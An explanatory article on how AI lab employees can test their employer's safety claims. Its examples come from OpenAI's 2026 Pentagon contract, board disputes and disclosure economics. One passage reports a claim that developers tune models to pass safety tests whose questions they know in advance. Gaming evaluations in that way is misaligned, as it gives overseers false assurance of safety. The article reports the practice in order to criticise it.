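# How AI Lab Employees Can Check Their Employer's Safety Claims

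## What staff are told and what they can see

In February 2026 an OpenAI employee wrote on a public forum that he would have reason to quit if the company had misdescribed its new deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI had just agreed to supply AI models for classified military work, and said the agreement kept the models out of mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. To check that, he would need the signed contract and, later, some record of how the military used the models. Few people at OpenAI can open the contract, and possibly nobody there can see everything the military does with the models.

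A safety claim is a company's statement about limits, safeguards, tests or decisions meant to prevent harm from its AI. Staff hear such claims at company meetings and read them in public posts, and some weigh them when deciding whether to stay. Employees struggle to judge these claims because management has relevant information that they lack. The public has even less. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter from thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about their systems' risks and have only weak duties to share it. The letter argues that employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But they can do so only if they know enough, and an employee usually knows only one project well.

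### Three kinds of claim

Some claims are about what a contract allows a customer to do with a model. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed three red lines, or uses the company says it will not permit, and printed some of the contract's clauses. The full signed agreement, with its amendments and any documents it refers to, would settle such a claim. The company's lawyers, the executives who negotiated the agreement and the customer all hold it. An extract is weaker evidence because an omitted clause can change the effect of a published one. A company may also publish terms before they are signed. OpenAI posted revised terms on 2 March 2026, and the next day SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) relayed an Axios report that the parties had not yet formally signed them.

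Claims about deployments concern which safeguards run once a customer has the model and what people use it for. The evidence is in usage logs, settings that show which filters were on, and alerts from the safety stack (the filters, classifiers and monitoring that a company runs around a deployed model). Who holds this evidence depends on where the model runs. OpenAI said that it would serve the Pentagon from the cloud, with its own safety stack, and could therefore "independently verify" that nobody crossed the red lines. By contrast, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models and no way to shut them down once the Pentagon deploys them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was fighting a government accusation of meddling in military operations, so it had a motive to stress how little it controls. If the filing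 is right, the Pentagon holds the usage record and Anthropic has none. An ordinary business customer can get a similar result through zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider keeps no record of what customers send or receive. Even an employee with every permission in the company would then have no record of those exchanges to read.

Claims about internal decisions are statements that the company ran a test, funded a team or followed its own rules before a release. The relevant documents are test results, written recommendations, approvals and meeting minutes, held by the safety teams, the executives and the board.

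A safety framework is a company's published rules for which safeguards a model needs if it has certain dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI first placed a model at Critical in September 2026, when it judged in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

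A system card is a company's own summary of a new model's tests and risks, published with the model. Most of the underlying data stays inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, also commits the company to documenting why it finds a model's remaining risk acceptable and what would undermine that judgment. For an employee who doubts a release, that justification is probably the better thing to ask for.

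At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to the company's announcement of its updated Preparedness Framework. Executives can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The committee can delay a launch, but Jay Peters of The Verge reported in 2024 that company leadership would brief it on the safety evaluations, so it gets much of its information from the people it oversees.

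### Who can see which record

Companies do not publish who can open which files, so the table is based on what each job normally requires. Access differs between companies, and people whom managers admit to a sensitive project will see more of that project.

| Role | Contracts | Deployments | Internal decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientist | Public extracts and management's account | Little beyond general statistics | Own experiments; seldom the approval papers |
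| Safety evaluator | Public extracts and management's account | Safeguard tests before release; rarely live customer traffic | Own test results, and whether the system card matches them |
| Engineer placed with a customer | Technical requirements; often not the legal terms | Actual settings and some actual use, for one customer | Little |
| Company lawyer | Full text and drafts, for contracts in their care | Incidents that raise legal questions | Legal advice on release duties |
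| Executive | Full text, or a lawyer's summary | Summaries and escalated incidents; classified use only with clearance | Recommendations and the final approval |
| Board member | Summaries; full text on request | What management reports | Briefings; documents on request |

Safety evaluators are well placed to check their employer's claims because they can compare their own results with the published system card without special permission. An engineer placed with a military customer may know the most about how the lab's models are used in practice, but may also face the tightest limits on describing it. OpenAI promised that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would be involved in its Pentagon work, but they cannot share classified details with colleagues who lack clearance.

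Even senior people at a lab may not be told about major decisions. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2024) that chief executive Sam Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified in 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that a release had happened without any communication to it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Neither woman is a neutral witness, since Toner was defending the board's decision to dismiss Altman, and Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and was testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Still, their accounts agree that management launched the company's most important product without telling the board.

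### Why the gap exists

Much of the secrecy inside AI labs is deliberate, and some of the reasons for it are good. After OpenAI began to suspect that the Chinese company DeepSeek had copied its models, it tightened a practice called "tenting". Only people whom managers have admitted to a project may see its code and data or, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, discuss it with the team. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after a year, described life at the company in a blog post that Gizmodo summarised as a portrait of extreme secrecy. Need-to-know rules protect models from thieves and spies, but they also leave a researcher in one tent with no routine way to check a claim about another. OpenAI says that it monitors staff activity for anomalies to defend against insider threats, so an employee who starts opening files unrelated to their work may look like one.

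Classification is harder to get around because a company cannot waive it. US rules require both a clearance and a need to know for access, and the government decides who has them. An executive without access can sincerely pass on an assurance about a classified deployment that no one in the room can check.

Staff sign confidentiality agreements to protect commercial secrets, including prices, customer details and unreleased products. The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* accepts that companies may guard trade secrets, but objects to agreements so broad that staff can raise concerns only with the companies that may be failing to address them.

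Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The company is the client, and it may lose this protection if it circulates the advice too widely. Its lawyers therefore have a sound reason to withhold a memo on what a contract permits, even a reassuring one. Privilege does not normally cover the contract itself, so independent lawyers could review it without the company handing over its own legal advice. Fortune (2026) reported that, during the Pentagon dispute, OpenAI staff and outside analysts wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and share their analysis with concerned employees.

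Finally, a deal can be announced before staff have a realistic chance to study its terms. Sharon Goldman (2026) reported that Altman told an all-hands meeting on a Friday afternoon that an agreement with the Pentagon was emerging, then announced it publicly a few hours later. *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* (Gold, 2026) reports that he told employees the following Tuesday that rushing the deal out had been a "mistake".

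### Why staff may not look hard

Even when they have access to information, many AI employees have a reason not to look for bad news, because they hold a large part of their wealth in company shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

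Loyalty also matters, whether to the boss or to the company. The consultancy Gladstone AI spoke with more than 200 experts, including staff at the leading labs, for a report commissioned by the US State Department. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) quoted the report's co-author as saying that many of those with concerns expected to lose influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had at times deceived her. Khaleej Times reported that she still wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023 because she feared that the company would fall apart.

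Trusting colleagues is usually reasonable, so it is harder to notice when that trust is misplaced. A colleague who has read the contract can give good evidence about it, but one who only heard about it from a manager adds nothing to what the manager said. Ten people repeating the manager's assurance can feel like ten confirmations, even though they all rely on the same source.

Some employees speak publicly despite these pressures. Gold found that OpenAI employees were criticising the Pentagon deal under their own names in March 2026, and that one who works on safety publicly asked for independent legal counsel to analyse the new terms.

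### Four ways a claim can fail

**A lie** is a false statement by someone who knows it is false. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had excused a new model from review by the company's deployment safety board. Asked under oath whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She had compared his account with that of the company's top lawyer, and said the two were "not the same thing" in testimony that Reuters reported and the claim-checking site Lenz reproduces. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in late 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to the GPT-4 model, when it had approved one. Toner found the discrepancy by asking for the paperwork, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim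 Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, which draws on an investigation by The New Yorker. Checking a suspected lie requires a source that the speaker does not control, though paperwork can prove a statement false without proving that the speaker knew it was.

To staff, a sincere mistake by management looks the same as deception. On the Pentagon contract, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein told The Intercept (2026) that OpenAI might know its red lines were fake, or might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. Testing an executive's honesty is useless in the second case, because the executive would pass. A competent independent reading of the contract would help, as would the Pentagon's own interpretation if anyone can get it.

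**A true but misleading statement** can pass both of those checks. Suppose a company says that its model passed every safety test. According to Perrigo, the Gladstone report warned that developers can tune a model to pass tests whose questions they know in advance, and cited an expert with direct knowledge who believed that one unnamed lab was doing so. The company's claim would then be accurate but very weak evidence of safety. Similarly, in August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI replied that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). They could both be right if the team kept its name but its work moved elsewhere. Employees can ask more narrowly who was on the team in June, who is on it now, and what its members can block.

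**A promise that the company later changes** may have been honest at the time. On 12 September 2026 Altman pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access close to an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He hoped it would lead to the full version, a possibility that OpenAI's phrase "first phase" leaves open.

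Changes can also make a policy more cautious. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework as Astra neared the Critical threshold, and that new monitoring would add about 20% to computing costs. Either way, employees can check what changed by comparing dated copies of the old and new wording. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, with reasons, within 30 days. That promise does not cover a chief executive's public pledges, so employees who want to compare those have to keep the original wording themselves.

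## Turning a safety claim into something that can be tested

Many of the assurances that AI companies give their staff are too vague to be proven false. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) lists typical claims by AI developers, including a promise to follow the data usage protocols the company has specified and a promise to act in line with society's interests. Anyone with the protocols and the access logs could check the first promise, but the second is too vague to disprove with any log. The paper calls a claim verifiable if it is precise enough to be falsifiable and people can use evidence to judge how likely it is to be true, even if they can't prove it beyond doubt.

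### Restating the claim

An employee can often turn a vague assurance into a verifiable claim in six steps:

1. Write down the exact words, who said them and when. Memory is unreliable, and companies edit web pages.
2. Replace vague words, such as "robust" or "prioritise", with words that two people would apply in the same way.
3. Name who must do what, and by when.
4. Name the record that would exist if the claim were true, such as a signed clause, a usage log or a dated approval.
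5. Say what someone would see if the claim were false. If the answer is "nothing different", go back to the second step.
6. Set a date for checking again, because a true claim can stop being true.

The table applies these steps to two invented claims.

| Step | "Safety comes first" | "A tenth of our computing power goes to safety research" |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker and date | Chief executive, staff meeting, 12 January | Head of research, company blog, 12 January |
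| Vague words replaced | The company will postpone a launch if any safety test that its own rules require is unfinished | Safety research teams will use at least 10% of all the chip-hours the company consumes, including those that serve customers |
| Who, what, by when | The executive who approves launches confirms, before each one, that every required test is complete | The infrastructure team gives safety teams enough chips to average 10% over the calendar year |
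| Record if true | Test reports that all predate the launch approval | Monthly usage accounts for each team |
| Sight if false | An approval that predates the last required report | A lower share in the accounts, or refusals of safety teams' requests while they are below 10% |
| Next check | The next major launch | Every quarter, with a final count the following January |

The testable version of "safety comes first" covers only one kind of decision, while the original is about the company's priorities in general. A company could keep the narrower promise while understaffing its safety research. Brundage and colleagues accept that a broad claim will probably need many kinds of evidence, and that some important claims cannot be verified at all. They borrow a method called "claims, arguments and evidence" from the aviation and nuclear industries. An engineer splits a broad claim into smaller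 ones, attaches evidence to each, and writes out the argument for why the evidence supports it. If a smaller claim has no justification, the engineer labels it an assumption. For "safety comes first", the smaller claims might include that launches wait for tests and that managers do not punish people who report problems. Most employees could find some evidence about launches, but would probably have to label the claim about punishment an assumption.

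An employee who rewrites a promise to make it testable can turn it into one that nobody made, and then blame the company for breaking it. The simplest protection is to send the new version to the person who made the promise and ask them to confirm or correct it. If they won't endorse any specific version, the original probably did not commit the company to much.

The percentage in the claim about computing power means little unless we know what it is a percentage of. Suppose the company owns 100,000 chips when it makes the promise, sets aside 10,000 for safety and then doubles its fleet. The safety teams now have 10% of the original fleet but 5% of the current one, so management and a researcher could cite different figures and both be correct. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% raised the same kind of question. "Safety research" also needs a definition, because a company could otherwise count work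 on ordinary product filters. Brundage and colleagues recommended that at least one AI lab measure the computing power behind a single project in great detail, partly to make such claims easier to compare.

### How much a reassurance is worth

The fifth step matters most because evidence is useful only when it would probably look different if the claim were false. Bayes' rule, a standard rule in probability theory, can be used to calculate how much the evidence should change one's belief in the claim.

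Imagine 200 companies that have made the same safety claim, which is true at 100 of them. An employee who cannot tell which kind of company they work for should start out 50% confident in the claim. Suppose management reassures staff at 95 of the 100 companies where the claim is true, and at 80 of the 100 where it is false. Staff at 175 companies then hear the reassurance, and the claim is true at 95 of those, so an employee who hears it should move from 50% to 54%.

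Now suppose an independent lawyer reads the full document. The lawyer would approve it at 90 of the companies where the claim is true and at 10 of those where it is false. Of the 100 approvals, 90 are correct, so an approval should raise the employee's confidence in the claim from 50% to 90%.

The general rule is easiest to write in odds, where 50% is odds of 1 to 1:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

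The ratio in brackets is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, for the reassurance and 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, for the lawyer's approval. A sceptical employee who started at 20% would move to 23% after the reassurance or to 69% after the approval.

These probabilities are made up, but 0.80 is not unreasonably high, since managers reassure staff both when they are lying and when they are mistaken. Nobody knows the real figures, but employees can get most of the benefit by asking whether they would have heard the same thing if the claim were false.

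Precise questions also produce better evidence. A false written statement about a named clause is easy to expose later, so an executive risks more by making one than by giving a general reassurance that turns out to be wrong. Suppose the claim is true at 100 of 200 companies, and management would put the specific version in writing at 70 of those 100 and at 20 of the others. Getting it in writing would then raise the employee's belief in the claim from 50% to 78%, and a refusal would lower it to 27%.

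### Ten colleagues, one briefing

An employee who finds management's word unconvincing may ask colleagues. Ten independent reassurances, each as weak as the one above, would together raise belief from 50% to 85%. But if all ten colleagues are repeating the same briefing, and would have repeated it whether or not it was true, belief should still be 54%.

People are bad at making this correction. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 American adults invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same mix, except that all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. On a 100-point scale, readers who saw four experts were 15 points more confident of improvement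 than the third group. Readers who saw one expert cited four times were 13 points more confident than the third group, and the difference between them and the four-expert group was not statistically significant.

Most participants had noticed the repetition, since they could generally identify afterwards which experts the articles had cited. Perhaps they assumed that the journalists had checked the expert's claims. Yousif and colleagues tested this by replacing the articles with essays by students, who could not have verified the claims, and got nearly the same result. The effect appeared even among people who had just said that several independent sources were more believable than one repeated source.

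*Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* describes a later experiment with more encouraging results. People on a mock social media site gave repeated and independent claims similar weight when they had seen only a few, but gave the independent ones more weight as the number grew. Employees checking an office rumour may never hear enough claims to start making this distinction, since most people ask only two or three colleagues.

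Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes a model in which each person assumes that everyone before them judged from private information alone. The earliest opinions then get far too much weight, and the group can become very confident of something false. In a company, the earliest opinions usually come from the people management briefed first.

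A colleague who repeats a briefing can still add evidence, because colleagues can choose what to repeat. The philosopher Alvin Goldman had argued against simply counting experts, partly on the principle that opinions which are not independent carry no extra weight. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that this principle is not true in general. Suppose one colleague negotiates government contracts for a living and might spot an error in the briefing, so she would pass it on with probability 0.9 if it were true but only 0.6 if it were false. Hearing it from her as well would raise the employee's belief from 54% to 64%. Asking colleagues "how do you know?" is usually enough to tell which of them could have noticed a mistake.

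### What companies choose to show

Companies sometimes release part of a document. This is better evidence than a verbal assurance, but the company chose which part to release. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who knows many facts about a product and a buyer who can take in only a few. The salesman can hide facts but cannot misstate them. Milgrom proved that there is a stable outcome in which the salesman always reports the most favourable facts and the buyer assumes that every hidden fact is no better than the least favourable one reported.

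Staff can read an excerpt in the same way. If a company publishes a few clauses of a long contract, as OpenAI did with its Pentagon agreement, those clauses are probably the strongest it has on the point in dispute. The company need not be dishonest for this to happen, since people who want to reassure an audience naturally pick the most reassuring passage.

Even a good lawyer cannot fully make up for a selective excerpt, because the omitted clauses may weaken the ones shown. In the example of the 200 companies, a lawyer who sees only the chosen clauses might approve them at 90 of the companies where the claim is true and at 70 of the others. The lawyer's approval would then raise confidence in the claim from 50% to only 56%, whereas a reading of the whole document would raise it to 90%.

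### When silence is bad news

Companies often disclose nothing. Two 1981 results in the economics of voluntary disclosure bear on whether staff should hold that against them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gave the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie about it, but may stay silent or say something vague. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does best to state the true number.

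Economists call this process unravelling. By the same logic, if a company could easily settle staff's worries by showing them a contract clause but doesn't, staff should suspect that the clause is weak or missing.

The argument only works for statements that someone can check. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which a buyer can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is not detailed enough to verify. "Safety comes first" is not detailed enough either, so an employee has to restate it as something checkable before drawing conclusions from silence.

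Milgrom set out further conditions. Disclosure must cost nothing, false reports must be impossible, and the buyer must be able to tell when the seller is withholding something. He acknowledged that the last condition is extreme, since it amounts to letting the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." AI companies rarely meet all of these conditions. An executive can make a false statement in a meeting, and an employee who doesn't know that a side agreement exists won't notice that it was left out.

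People also tend to draw weaker conclusions from silence than the theory justifies. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran laboratory games in which one player decided whether to reveal private information to another. Players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many of the players receiving it were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Staff at AI companies seldom get such feedback, because they may not learn for years, if ever, what a silence concealed, and many of them probably trust silence too much as a result.

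### When silence means little

*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises two standard exceptions to the disclosure argument. Disclosure may be costly, or outsiders may doubt whether the other side has the information.

Classified material is the clearest example of information that is risky to disclose. An executive who revealed a classified annex could go to prison, even if its contents were reassuring. Management at all 200 companies would therefore stay silent about the annex, so the silence would leave an employee's belief at 50%.

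A small disclosure cost is a much weaker excuse for silence. In the model of *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure remains possible as long as the cost never exceeds the value of what the company would reveal, even for the worst possible news. A lawyer can black out the prices in a contract in an afternoon, which hardly explains months of silence about a safety clause. But in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, where people privately know how old their information is, any cost of proving its date rules out full disclosure. Only people with fresh information pay to prove it, and the rest keep quiet. Employees therefore have reason to ask when management last checked a claim, because an undated assurance may be old.

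The other exception is that management may not know, as when an executive lacks clearance for a classified deployment. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), people may not disclose everything when outsiders are unsure how much evidence they have and they cannot prove they lack it. An employee should therefore ask whether management has the information before drawing conclusions from its silence. "We don't know" is a useful answer, particularly if the company has told staff that it monitors the deployment.

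A restricted or missing document does not prove a cover-up, though employees who have learned to distrust reassurance may assume it does. Even Brundage and colleagues, who wanted much more openness from AI developers, accepted that privacy, safety and competition make full publication inappropriate in some cases. A document may be missing because people approved something in conversation or filed the paperwork in an odd place.

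A failed search is stronger evidence that a document doesn't exist if the search was likely to find it. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 50% chance that a test report exists, but can open only a tenth of the folders where it might be. They would miss an existing report nine times out of ten, so finding nothing should lower their estimate only to 47%. A statement from the person responsible for keeping such reports that there isn't one is much stronger evidence. If that person would say this 5% of the time when the report exists and 90% of the time when it doesn't, the employee's estimate should fall from 50% to about 5%.

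When a company gives a good reason for secrecy, an employee can ask for something the reason doesn't cover. Trade secrets may justify hiding a price in a contract but not the clause below it. If the terms are classified, management can often still say whether a cleared lawyer from outside the negotiating team has read them all. If management refuses to say and doesn't explain why, the disclosure argument applies again, because it could have answered with almost no effort or risk.

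A company can also offer a guarantee in place of proof. Grossman pointed out that car buyers cannot easily judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can see whether it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdowns can substitute for proof of quality. Similarly, an AI company that cannot show staff a customer contract could promise to pay out the unvested shares of anyone who leaves after a court or official inspector finds that the customer crossed a red line. This would be better evidence than more verbal reassurance, because the promise would be expensive to make if management expected such a finding.

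## Checking what a contract permits

Anyone checking a claim about a contract first has to establish which document is the contract. This proved difficult with OpenAI's Pentagon deal. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes documents that the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. One version of the contract, labelled P00003, called for national security models with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicated that OpenAI had accepted P00003. A lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that P00003 was the executed contract, told the reporters hours later to disregard that, and said days later that it was not the final version. OpenAI said that it had rejected the phrase and that the final agreement left it out. A Pentagon spokesman said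 that no active contract with OpenAI contains it. They may well be right, but neither produced the correct document.

An employee should therefore ask for the signed agreement and every later modification, by number and date. A draft or superseded version can make the contract look better or worse than it is.

### From the announcement to the amendment

The deal grew out of a prototype agreement, worth up to $200 million, that OpenAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts within 180 days, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) by Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement law at George Washington University. This wording lets the customer use a model for anything the law allows. Anthropic would not sign without exceptions for mass domestic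 surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

OpenAI signed its contract with the Pentagon on 27 February. That evening Altman wrote on X that two of the company's main principles were human responsibility for the use of force and prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance. He said that the Pentagon agreed with them and that "we put them into our agreement", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026).

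The next day OpenAI published two paragraphs of the contract. The first lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. It also bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". The second requires intelligence work to comply with a list of laws, orders and directives. It bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", and bars using the system for domestic law enforcement except where the law permits it.

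On 2 March, after criticism from staff and the public, OpenAI announced two more sentences of contract language. The first opens with "Consistent with applicable laws" and provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and ...". In the second, "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data the government buys. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the services without a new agreement.

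OpenAI did not publish the clause excluding those agencies, the clause giving the company control of its safety stack, any definitions, or the terms on disputes and termination. The lawsuit filled few of these gaps. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages about four AI companies, including an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February. The government completely blacked out the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The Intercept found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, so we can infer little from the section's absence.

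### What the words cover

What a ban on "domestic surveillance" prohibits depends on what the phrase means, and the published text does not define it. Officials may lawfully buy citizens' location records from data brokers and analyse them, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026), though most people would call it surveillance if a government had an AI comb through the records of millions of citizens. Officials have also given ordinary words narrow meanings. *All Lawful Use*, an analysis by anonymous writers who consulted a national security lawyer, recalls that a Director of National Intelligence denied under oath that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. It explains that, in the government's vocabulary, officials "collect" data only when they query it.

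The March wording closes part of this gap by mentioning purchased data, but it covers "personal or identifiable information" without defining that either. Phone records with the names removed might fall outside it, even if an AI could easily work out whose they were. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, pointed out that "tracking" and "monitoring" could imply watching someone over time. A single query about who had visited a particular mosque might then be allowed. The term "U.S. persons" also has more than one meaning. The definition in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which the clause cites, generally includes citizens and permanent residents but not people on work visas, while the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches extends to many visa holders.

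The people who explain a contract to staff can get these points wrong. Before the amendment, someone on X asked Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercially available data at scale. She replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do this. The Intercept called her answer false, citing a declassified 2022 report by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

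OpenAI's red line is that nobody will use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the published clause meant to support it forbids this only where some other rule requires human control. *All Lawful Use* identifies the main rule as Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that requires weapon designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term. The clause doesn't require human control of a particular weapon if the Pentagon decides that none is needed.

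### What the limits add to the law

Much of the February text requires the Pentagon to obey laws it already has to obey. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), also by Tillipman, concludes that the excerpt gives OpenAI no free-standing right to prohibit an otherwise lawful use. Anthropic had sought that right.

Even if a contract clause only repeats existing law and places no new limits on the Pentagon, it can give OpenAI a remedy. OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of somebody else's Fourth Amendment rights, but with such a clause it could argue that the same conduct broke its own agreement.

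Employees can test any stated limit by checking whether it forbids anything the law allows. Little in the February excerpt clearly passes this test. The March addition probably does better, because buying Americans' data and using it to track them can be lawful, and the new wording appears to prohibit doing so deliberately.

### "Intentionally" and "the Department understands"

The word "intentionally" worries lawyers because of how the government has read it before. Under Section 702 of FISA, foreign intelligence surveillance may not "intentionally target" Americans. The NSA still acquired large numbers of Americans' messages, which it treated as "incidental" because it was aiming at foreigners. In 2011, at the NSA's request, the court that oversees such surveillance let officials search the collected messages for the phone numbers and email addresses of known Americans.

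If an analyst asks a model to map a foreign group's contacts and the output includes profiles of 5,000 Americans, the Pentagon could similarly argue that it never intended to surveil them. Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to cover foreseeable side effects, or sets rules for handling them.

The opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", can be read in two ways. It could mean that the Pentagon must follow those laws and also refrain from domestic surveillance. Or it could mean that the Pentagon must refrain only from surveillance that those laws already forbid, in which case the ban adds almost nothing to them. Tillipman thinks the rest of the published text makes the second reading more likely.

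Carson also objected to "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit". A government lawyer could argue that this is weaker than "this limitation prohibits", since it records one side's understanding, which might change. This seems less serious than the problem with "intentionally". The sentence begins "For the avoidance of doubt", a phrase lawyers normally use to rule out narrow readings, and the Pentagon would look bad in court if it disowned an understanding it had put in writing. But "this limitation prohibits" would have been safer and just as easy to write.

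### When two clauses conflict

When two clauses directly conflict, courts tend to apply the specific one over the general one, so the ban on surveillance would have a good chance of prevailing over the permission for "all lawful purposes". But a judge would usually first look for a reading that lets both clauses stand, and "consistent with applicable laws" allows one.

The more important conflict is between lawful use and OpenAI's filters. Suppose an officer asks a model to sort purchased location data, and an OpenAI classifier blocks the request even though it is lawful. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safety stack, but the contract permits all lawful purposes. Washington Technology points out that whether OpenAI can block such a request depends on wording that nobody has made public.

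Other evidence suggests that the Pentagon would not readily accept the refusal. In his January memo, Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this can reasonably be read to cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms. She also quotes Altman telling staff that he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". A company with a firm contractual right to its filters would not need to rely on the government's patience. Perhaps OpenAI has that right and Altman was speaking loosely, but an employee would have to read the clause to find out.

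### If the law changes later

OpenAI's most distinctive claim about the contract is that it preserves today's rules. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, Kahn (2026) reports Mulligan's explanation from a public question session. She said OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" wording but made the department name in the contract the laws that constrained it on surveillance and autonomy. Writing those laws into the contract, she said, "protects against changes in law or policy that we can't anticipate". If she is right, the contract adds protection beyond the law itself. If Congress loosened FISA next year, for example, the Pentagon would still have to follow the old version when using OpenAI's models.

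Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, cited "date stamps" in support. *All Lawful Use* found only one in the February excerpt, on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive, which the contract cites as "dtd 25 January 2023". The 1978 in the reference to FISA is part of the law's name. The excerpt gives no date for Executive Order 12333, which governs much of US intelligence work and which a president can amend without Congress.

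The lawyers disagreed about whether later changes to law and policy would apply under the contract. Carson thought that a plain reference to a law would normally include later amendments unless the contract explicitly said otherwise. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favourable to OpenAI on surveillance, writing on X that the contract did seem to hold the Pentagon to existing interpretations of existing surveillance law. But he did not think it obliged the Pentagon to keep its current weapons policy, which the department can rewrite at any time. In Washington Technology, Tillipman wrote that the reference to a dated directive gave OpenAI limited support, and that the result would depend on whether the contract adopts the rules "as in effect on" a particular date.

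OpenAI could settle this dispute by showing staff the sentence in the contract, if there is one, that says references to laws mean those laws as they stood on 27 February 2026. If the contract says this, Mulligan is right. Otherwise, her account describes what OpenAI intended, and a court might not enforce that.

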